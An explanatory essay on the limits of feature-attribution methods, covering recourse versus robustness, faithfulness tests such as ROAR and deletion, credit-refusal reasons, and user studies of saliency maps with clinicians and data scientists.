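A rejected loan applicant usually wants recourse, meaning something she could change to get the loan. She also has reason to want robust explanations, meaning that people with nearly identical applications get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no single attribution method can provide both for every model.

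Their definition of recourse is easy to meet. The person can change her features by a limited amount, and she is satisfied if the model's output then improves enough. She might want to be approved, to raise her credit score by a certain number of points, or to halve a predicted risk. The attribution provides recourse if it points towards any input within her reach that would satisfy her. The size of the scores doesn't matter, and if no input within her reach would satisfy her, any attribution is acceptable. Robustness means that the attribution is continuous, so a tiny change in the input never makes it jump.

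Suppose a bank approves short loans, because they are soon repaid, and long ones, because the monthly payments are low, but rejects terms between 8 and 12 years. For a term of x years, its model is:

f(x) = |x − 10| − 2

The bank approves the loan if f(x) is zero or more. Applicants can change the term by up to three years. A negative attribution for the term suggests a shorter loan, and a positive one suggests a longer loan.

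| Requested term | Approved terms within reach | Attribution has to be |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 years | 8 years or less | negative |
| 10 years | 8 years or less, 12 years or more | negative or positive, but not zero |
| 11.5 years | 12 years or more | positive |

As the requested term increases from 8.5 to 11.5 years, the attribution has to go from negative to positive. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. But every applicant in this range can get a loan by changing the term, and a score of zero doesn't indicate whether to lengthen or shorten it. So any attribution method must either be discontinuous or fail to show at least one applicant which way to change the term.

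SmoothGrad doesn't help the applicant who asks for a 10-year term. It averages equally many slopes of −1 and 1, so it gives the term a score of zero, even though she could get the loan by making the term shorter or longer. Fokkema and colleagues work out a similar case in which the output is x² and someone at x = 0 wants to increase the output.

Integrated Gradients scores can suggest changing an input in the wrong direction. In one example, the output is e^(−x²), which is highest at x = 0, and the user wants to lower it. With a baseline of 0, the score is negative for every other input. A user at x = 2 who takes the negative score as a reason to decrease x to 1 raises the output from about 0.02 to 0.37, whereas increasing x to 3 would have lowered it. Sundararajan and colleagues never meant the scores as directions for changing the input, but applicants who receive a list of scores may well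 read them that way.

Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired an example with images. A program compares the average brightness of the person with that of the background and rejects the picture if the squared difference is too small. When the two are equally bright, darkening either one would help. But for one such picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero, so their maps didn't show the user what to change.

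Counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input with a different outcome, always provide recourse, so they must sometimes change abruptly when the input changes slightly. An applicant who asks for slightly less than 10 years is told that 8 would be approved, while one who asks for slightly more is told that 12 would. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when it conflicts with avoiding such changes. That seems right here, since both applicants get advice that works.

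Their most practical suggestion is to give people several options instead of one. Everyone who asks for between 9 and 11 years could then receive the same advice, that both 8 and 12 years would be approved. The conflict also disappears if the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. If the bank approved every loan of up to 8 years and no others, the advice would always be to shorten the loan, and the nearest approved term would never jump. But only very simple models have this property.

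### How far the theorems reach

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers only complete methods, so it doesn't apply to many popular ones, including Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. The paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for conditional SHAP. The excluded methods aren't necessarily better. Guided Backpropagation, for example, is not complete, and its maps hardly depend on which class they are supposed to explain.

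The theorem also doesn't cover linear models or features that can't vary continuously. If a model's only input is whether an applicant owns a house, the baseline and the input are the only two possible values, and the applicant wants to know how the model's output differs between them.

Where the theorem applies, users "cannot conclude they do better than random guessing". They may still do better for their particular model, but they cannot tell from the scores.

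The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, but later papers sometimes describe it as something stronger. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and infer that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. But the theorem doesn't concern disagreement, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP each give income a score of −2 under both A and B. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

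Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, applies to every method that gives one list of scores. But it only establishes that problematic models exist. For some models, a method can both be robust and provide recourse. Conflicts between the two are probably common, though, because they arise whenever some people need to increase a feature, others need to decrease it, and those in between could do either. Adding a squared term to a linear model can be enough to create such a conflict.

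Caraker and colleagues prove that when some features are correlated, no ranking of features by overall importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that scores add up. If retraining can reverse the order of two interchangeable features, a ranking that never changes is wrong about some of the models. The only way to avoid this is to declare the two features tied, which gives up completeness. The proof takes four lines, and the researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that retraining reverses the order, which people can test on their own data.

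### Knowing more about the model

The score of −2 becomes useful if the applicant knows that the slope of the bank's model can't change quickly. The risk falls by 2 between an income of 0 and an income of 1, so its average slope is −2. If the slope can change by at most 3 per unit of income, it can be at most 1.5 above the average at the applicant's income. That makes it −0.5 or lower, so the risk must be falling there. Model A breaks this limit because its slope jumps from −2.75 to 1 at a single point.

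Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this kind of knowledge more generally, for tabular data. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output for the input in question. Then they keep only those that would also get the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs. Otherwise, the user learns nothing from it about the model's outputs on other inputs.

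By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. This doesn't contradict the proof that gradients work for small enough changes, because a user who knows nothing about the model can't tell how small the changes must be. Knowing a limit on how fast the slope can change helps, though knowing only a limit on its steepness doesn't. For example, if the gradient is 1 at the input and can change by at most 5 per unit, the output can't be falling anywhere within 0.2 of that input.

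SHAP has a similar problem with decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. The SHAP scores for an input depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite set of other examples using regions small enough to avoid the inputs that affect the scores, so the scores stay the same. This is true even of models that add up a separate tree for each feature, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The scores are informative if the tree's depth has a known limit. For example, a tree with at most three questions in a row has at most eight different outputs, so it can't fit every set of other examples.

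Günther and colleagues prove that if one gradient or SHAP explanation is uninformative for a class of models, any finite number of them are also uninformative. This goes against the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many cases to learn how a model works in general.

Their standard is strict because an explanation has to rule something out with certainty. A deep tree with tiny regions around particular customers counts as a possible model even if training would almost never produce it. A user who considers such trees unlikely can still learn something from an explanation, but the researchers leave merely probable conclusions for future work. They also say their results don't make explanations useless, since a fallible hint can be good enough for debugging code or exploring data.

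An applicant needs more than a hint to challenge a decision. Günther and colleagues say that whoever supplies the explanation should also provide information about the model, such as its complexity or its stability near this input. A bank could easily state the maximum depth of a single decision tree, but for a large neural network it would need to find a limit on how fast the slopes can change that is tight enough to rule out models like A.

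## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is faithful?

When two attribution maps of the same prediction differ, it isn't obvious whether either describes the network accurately. There is usually no correct map to compare them with, because people can mark where a dog is in a photograph but not which pixels the network relied on. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests, each of which has its own problems.

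### Comparing the map with the object

The simplest substitute for an answer key is the location of the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a point if its brightest pixel lies inside the object's outline. Another measure, intersection over union (IoU), keeps the pixels with at least half the map's highest score and compares that region with the object:

IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

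Sarpong and Commey point out that such measures confuse plausibility with faithfulness. In an example from Domeniconi and colleagues, every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If the network relies on the cross, a map that highlights it is faithful but would get no points.

Something similar may have happened in the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of tumour, take up about the same share of the picture (3.9% and 4.7%), but the brightest point of the researchers' own maps was inside 75% of the meningiomas and only 24% of the gliomas. Meningiomas have sharp borders, while gliomas grow into the surrounding tissue, so the network may have been responding to swelling outside the marked area. If so, the glioma maps could be right, but the pointing game can't distinguish them from bad maps.

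IoU also favours broad maps when objects are large. In the everyday photographs from the same study, objects cover 44% of the picture on average. A map that highlighted every pixel equally would therefore have an average IoU of 0.44, slightly above the 0.43 scored by the best method in the comparison.

### Removing what the map highlights

Other tests ignore the object and observe how the network responds to altered inputs. The deletion test removes the parts of the input in order of their scores, highest first, and averages the outputs along the way:

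deletion = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ f(x without its top k parts), for k = 0 to L

If the map is faithful, removing parts of the picture from most to least important should make the output fall quickly, so a low average output is good. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the picture and restores the parts in the same order, so a high average is good.

Some explanations are just a short list of features, R, such as the most important words in a review. Two tests for these are:

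comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the output falls a lot without the listed features. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because it measures how much the output falls when only those features remain.

Infidelity uses the scores themselves. The test changes the input by some amount I, predicts the fall in output from the scores φ, and squares the error:

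infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

### One review, two winners

These tests can disagree even about a very simple model. Suppose a model rates how positive a review is, from 0 to 10. The word "superb" or "wonderful" adds 6 points, but both together add no more than one of them, and "funny" adds 4. A review with all three words gets 10. One explanation of this rating names "superb" and another names "funny":

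| Explanation | Rating with this word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Rating without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| "funny" | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Sufficiency prefers "superb", because that word alone preserves more of the rating. Comprehensiveness prefers "funny", because "wonderful" makes up for the loss of "superb".

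Infidelity can also rank the same two attributions differently depending on which words the test removes. For "superb", "wonderful" and "funny", occlusion gives scores of 0, 0 and 4, and the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4. If the test removes one word at a time, occlusion predicts every change correctly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 6. If the test removes "superb" and "wonderful" together, the rating falls by 6. The Shapley values predict exactly that, but occlusion predicts no change, so its squared error is 36.

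*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of the tests sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank two explanations in opposite orders. It gives an example of a model with four features and three explanations of one output, where a different explanation scores best on each test.

### A blanked-out patch is strange too

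All of these tests also share a practical problem. The software has to paint over the pixels it removes, and a picture of a dog with a grey square over its head is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images the network was trained on. If the output falls, the network may have lost important evidence, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar grey square.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new copies of the network, trained on pictures altered the same way, got 63.5% right. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information a network needs, and the original network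 failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

How strange the altered pictures are also depends on the shape of the map. On the brain scans, the main version of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had the best insertion score of all the methods but did worse than most on deletion. The researchers say this is because their finely detailed map leads the test to remove scattered pixels, which damages the picture less than removing one solid blob. They also consider deletion least trustworthy on medical scans, because replacing tissue produces pictures far outside the training data. They have an interest in discounting a test on which their method did badly, but the result from Hooker and colleagues supports their general point.

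### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They calculate a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures. Since the new network has seen such pictures in training, a large fall in accuracy should mean that the map found pixels with important information. As controls, they also remove random pixels and pixels chosen by an edge detector.

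The researchers ran this test on ImageNet and on two other sets of photographs, one of birds and one of food. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random on all three datasets, no matter how many pixels were removed. SmoothGrad didn't help. Two variants of it did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

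Part of the failure may come from the signs of the scores. A dog's narrow head could count as evidence for "whippet" and against "greyhound", so it gets a negative score on the greyhound map. ROAR removes the highest scores first and leaves the head in the picture, where the new network can learn to use it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes this problem and proves that such features can become more informative after others are removed. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores of the three basic methods made them slightly better than random.

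The shape of the removed area has a much larger effect. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network identified 71% of the birds when they removed scattered random pixels, but only 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Neither choice depends on the network, but a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours much more easily than it can infer a missing head.

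Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several methods before running ROAR. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, so the blurring result casts doubt on the success of those two methods. A method that removes solid areas can more easily beat a control that removes scattered random pixels. Removing a random rectangle would have been a harder control.

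The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a bird, painting over the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the species from the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that this leak of information is significant for popular methods on real data, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the test in effect creates a new spurious cue. The 2022 paper proposes a variant called ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that the network can't easily detect where the hole was. ROAD doesn't solve the shape problem, however, since blurring the maps improved its results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

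### A retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the more basic objection that the network they test is not the one the maps explain. They reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contain the same information.

That second possibility is serious. Suppose a network tells wolves from huskies by the snow. A faithful map highlights the snow, so ROAR removes the snow from every picture and trains a new network. If the new network learns to recognise the animals' faces and does just as well, the faithful map gets a bad result. Song and colleagues construct a case in which a map that contains no information about the model gets a better ROAR result than one that shows exactly which feature the model is supposed to rely on.

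Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR has the same weakness. They generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 were related to the answer, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were removed, whereas with retraining it stayed the same until the informative ones began to be removed. The researchers took this to mean that only ROAR had detected the bad ranking. But their model was linear, and removing a feature with zero weight from a linear model has no effect, so the original model must have used some of the 12 features. They contained the same noise as the other 4, so the model could use them to subtract that noise, as the parcel model subtracts the weight of the box. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model depended on uninformative features,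 even though the ranking was wrong to present them as informative.

ROAR therefore measures how much information about the answer the data loses when the pixels a map highlights are removed. This is more useful for studying wolves than for auditing a particular wolf detector. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and the result describes a whole method, so a doctor can't use it to check whether the map of one scan is faithful.

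Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, may not need retraining, because software can leave patches out of the sequence instead of painting over them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared ordinary networks with copies trained on pictures missing half their patches. The two versions of a convolutional network reacted very differently to missing patches, but the two versions of a vision transformer behaved largely the same. This suggests that researchers can test the original transformer directly.

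### Pictures with a known answer

Researchers can also create data for which they know the correct attribution map. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The networks they trained identified about 99% of the shapes, and the researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct map.

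They used these pictures to test the faithfulness measures, calculating how similar each map was to the correct one and checking whether the most similar maps scored highly on each measure. Average Drop, a widely used measure, did worst. It multiplies the picture by the map, so that only highlighted areas stay bright, and records how much the network's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score.

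A measure called ADCC tries to prevent this by also rewarding small maps, and maps that stay similar when the method explains the masked picture. Domeniconi and colleagues fooled it with a map that gave every pixel a score of 0.5, except for one pixel with 0 and another with 1. This map merely dims the picture, but it did about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. ROAD correctly gave it a low score. In the version that Domeniconi and colleagues used, which needs no retraining, ROAD compares removing the lowest-scoring pixels with removing the highest-scoring ones:

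ROAD = average over k of [f(x without its bottom k pixels) − f(x without its top k pixels)]

This formula uses only the ranking of the pixels, so a map with one very bright spot and a map with a gentle slope get the same result if their pixels rank in the same order.

Scoring a map against the whole shape also assumes that the network uses the whole shape. The background can't help the network, but it might recognise a triangle by one corner. A faithful map would then highlight only that corner and score lower for omitting the rest. As the 16-feature example shows, the features that determine the answer in the data may not be the ones the model uses.

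Tests on simple pictures may also be a poor guide to complicated ones. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to create correct maps by generating pictures from simple rules. They could do this only for very simple models, and they learned little from the results about what happened with a more complex network and real photographs.

### Do the tests give consistent results?

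Tomsett and colleagues had no correct maps to compare against, so they checked whether faithfulness tests are consistent rather than whether they are accurate. They borrowed their method from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners would rank the same candidates in the same order. Tomsett and colleagues checked whether a faithfulness test would rank four attribution methods and an edge detector in the same order on each of 10,000 small photographs.

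Krippendorff's α measures the agreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means that the methods rank in the same order for every photograph, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any version of any test was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked last on that test for most photographs. So even if a method has the best average, users can't assume that its map of the next photograph will be the most faithful.

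The averages also depended on the order of deletion and the replacement colour. When the researchers deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. When the researchers deleted the least important pixels first, so that a small fall in output was good, the order reversed, with gradient times input last and the edge detector among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, such as sky, and painting over these removes little that the network needs.

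For SHAP, if deleting a photograph's most important pixels lowered the output a lot, deleting its least important pixels tended to do so too. The two falls had a correlation of 0.77 across photographs. This suggests that the tests partly measure how sensitive the network's output is to any change in a given photograph.

Low agreement between photographs isn't necessarily a fault in the test, because one method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships. Tomsett and colleagues also studied only one network and stress that their results may not apply to others. But switching from average to random colours doesn't change how faithful a map is, so a ranking that depends on which colours are used is a poor basis for choosing a method.

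### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement alone would not settle all these disagreements, because faithfulness is "incompletely specified" until someone says what the explanation claims about the model. Two measures of faithfulness can disagree without either being wrong if they test different claims, just as the fastest runner over 100 metres may not be the fastest over a marathon.

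Suppose the word "superb" is given as the explanation for a review's rating of 10. This explanation is false if it means that the rating depends on the word, because the rating stays at 10 without it, but true if it means that the word is enough for a fairly high rating. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing tests differ in three choices: which altered inputs they compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

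This explains why sensible tests can rank different methods first, but it doesn't justify every disagreement. Few people would interpret a heatmap as one claim about grey patches and another about patches of random colour. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the choice of filling may be part of the claim or a source of measurement error, depending on the setting. Their framework covers only tests that query a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR.

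### The reasons for refusing credit

Their main example is credit refusals in the US, where the law partly specifies what an explanation must claim. A lender that refuses someone credit has to state the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

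Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to explain a credit applicant's predicted risk, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history and late payments, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

The reference profile affects which reasons the applicant receives. The bank's researchers discuss several options, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile for each factor. Suppose that profile has 20 years of credit history, the applicant has 10, and people who only just qualify typically have 8. Her notice could then list a short credit history, although hers is long enough. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the borderline, because the notice should explain why an applicant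 was refused instead of approved. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

It is harder to decide what to do about interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are therefore 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, and a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. An alternative notice could list high credit use and late payments:

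| Notice | Risk added by these two factors alone | Fall in risk if both were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| High credit use and late payments | 3 | 7 |

Sufficiency favours the first notice and comprehensiveness the second, so the lender can't choose between them just by asking which is more faithful.

The purpose of the notices gives some guidance. Congress wanted them to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. They should also help applicants improve their position and find mistakes in their records. If the lender's figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the applicant's risk score by 4, more than correcting any factor on the first notice would. But the first notice doesn't list credit use, so it gives her no reason to check that figure.

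This counts against ranking reasons by their Shapley values, but Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so a notice based on that ranking would omit both.

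## Do the maps help the people who use them?

A bank's refusal letter can list the right factors and still leave the applicant with the wrong idea of why she was refused credit. Researchers measure whether explanations help people by asking how much they like or trust an explanation, testing whether they can predict what the model will do, or checking whether they make better decisions. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a doctor may find a heatmap reassuring but have no idea how the network would classify the next scan, and may accept a wrong diagnosis.

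### What ratings can show

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* includes a survey of 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They saw gradient maps from three kinds of network, without knowing which kind each map came from. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. The third had adversarial training plus a step that blurs the signals inside the network. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the network's decision (sufficiency) and whether it made them trust the classification.

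| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on clothing pictures | Accuracy on small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave higher trust ratings to the networks that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as the others. Those networks resist tampering much better, but the students couldn't have seen that in the maps. They praised the best-rated maps for having little noise and matching the object, which are signs of plausibility. On the clothing pictures, the ROAD measure of faithfulness was nearly the same for the three kinds of network (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23).

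These ratings show that people prefer cleaner maps, which matters because a map has to be readable to be useful. But the ratings don't measure whether the students understood the networks better, since nobody asked them to predict an answer or find a mistake.

People can also misjudge their own understanding. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood the explanations better than they did. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), however, people who felt confident about using SHAP also tended to answer the study's questions correctly.

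### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested understanding directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 participants recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers, and most also saw a saliency map for each picture. All participants then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures, without maps. Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map could give away the answer without helping participants understand how the network works.

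There were three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused two species of fox, and participants had to work out when. Some participants saw no maps, and others saw maps that mark whatever stands out in a picture without using the network at all. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over the three tests:

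| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map that ignores the network | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad reliably helped people with the huskies. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reliably helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. The best method therefore depends on the task, perhaps because a coarse blob is enough to point out a background, while showing the veins and edges of a leaf takes finer detail.

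Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on the fox images because they show which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features of those parts mattered. A map may highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their length, width or colour affected the network's decision. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the maps helped.

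That explanation is plausible, but three tasks are few to test it on, since anything else distinctive about the fox task would produce a similar pattern. For example, the researchers chose the two foxes because the network often confused them, so the network may not have followed any rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 pictures.

The results also cast doubt on choosing methods by their faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues found that methods that scored better on the deletion test were no more useful to people, and possibly less so. A faithful map can still be too complicated for people to learn from.

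### Deciding whether to accept an answer

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special expertise to judge whether a network's label for a picture was right. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. One group saw only these. Others also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. Another group also saw a heatmap from a program that finds the main object without using the network being explained. The last group also saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

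On ImageNet pictures, including some altered to fool the network, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM and 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation. They were right 72.1% of the time with the heatmap that did not depend on the network, and the differences between the three heatmaps were not statistically significant. With the similar training pictures, they were right 76.1% of the time.

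The researchers also estimated that, on ImageNet's natural mix of pictures, people would be 84.8% accurate without an explanation and up to 88.8% accurate with a heatmap. The network labels most of these pictures correctly, so users who accept more labels do better. Much of the gain seems to come from easy pictures with correct labels, of which Grad-CAM users accepted 98% and people without an explanation accepted 92%.

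The danger of this shows up with dog breeds, which few people know well. For unaltered pictures, half of them correctly labelled, these are the percentages of labels that people accepted:

| Extra information | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| Heatmap that ignores the network | 71.2 | 53.8 |
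| Three similar training pictures | 79.6 | 67.0 |

With Extremal Perturbation, people accepted about 4 percentage points more of the correct labels but 9 more of the wrong ones. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the network is right:

accuracy of decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of labels that are correct, a is the share of correct labels that people accept, and r is the share of wrong labels that they reject. With the figures above, Extremal Perturbation would improve decisions on average only if the network were right more than about 70% of the time, assuming the pictures stayed equally difficult. Even then, it would make people worse at catching mistakes.

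### How a plausible map makes a wrong answer convincing

Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right. Suppose a network labels a photo of a whippet on a sofa as a greyhound, and the map highlights the dog. The user can rule out that the sofa misled the network. But the map would probably look much the same if the label were correct, so it doesn't help the user judge whether the dog is a greyhound. A user who treats the map as evidence for the label anyway will find the wrong answer more convincing.

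The map may be perfectly faithful here, because the network could have used the dog's body to reach its wrong answer. The user's mistake is to treat evidence that the network used the dog as evidence that it identified the dog correctly. Better attribution methods can't prevent that mistake, though unfaithful maps can contribute to it by highlighting a dog when the network relied on the grass.

Measures of how well a map covers the object are poor predictors of whether the map will help people. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such measures, including the pointing game and IoU, with the accuracy of people's decisions on individual pictures, and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22.

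### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors might use a map to find an abnormality as well as to judge the network. Researchers tested seven saliency methods on ten findings in chest X-rays, using areas marked by two radiologists as the reference and three other radiologists as a human benchmark. All seven located the findings less accurately than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the reference areas was 24% lower than the benchmark's on average, and 76% lower for lung lesions. The gap was widest for small or irregular findings, which are also easy for a doctor to miss. As with the glioma maps, the methods may not be the only cause of these errors, but a doctor who looks only where the map is bright could still miss the lesion.

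Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether maps help clinicians notice bad advice. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

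| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

These changes are in percentage points, relative to 73.0% accuracy without AI. Adding heatmaps to biased advice made no statistically significant difference to clinicians' accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

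Bad attribution methods don't explain this result. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps explicitly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But the heatmaps showed only where these features were. To benefit, a clinician had to see a bright area over bone, realise that the model was responding to the bone's density, and recognise low density as a sign of age.

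Ud Din and colleagues describe a larger set, 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists. Heatmaps, with or without numbers, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so faults in an attribution method can't explain this failure either. An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked no more at saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Even a map that reveals a problem may therefore go unnoticed.

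### Data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools and surveyed 197. The tools were SHAP and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can inspect the curves.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) summarises a study in which many participants had an inaccurate idea of what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used the tools to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. This is more serious than misreading one chart, because a model approved on that basis may be used for thousands of decisions.

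The paper also describes a data scientist whose stakeholders questioned some counterintuitive SHAP scores. The data scientist reminded them that models don't approach data as humans do. That is true, but it can excuse almost any result. If people treat sensible scores as evidence for a model but dismiss strange ones, the explanation can never reveal a fault. Earlier interviews showed that data scientists chose between conflicting explanations partly by intuition, which has a similar effect.

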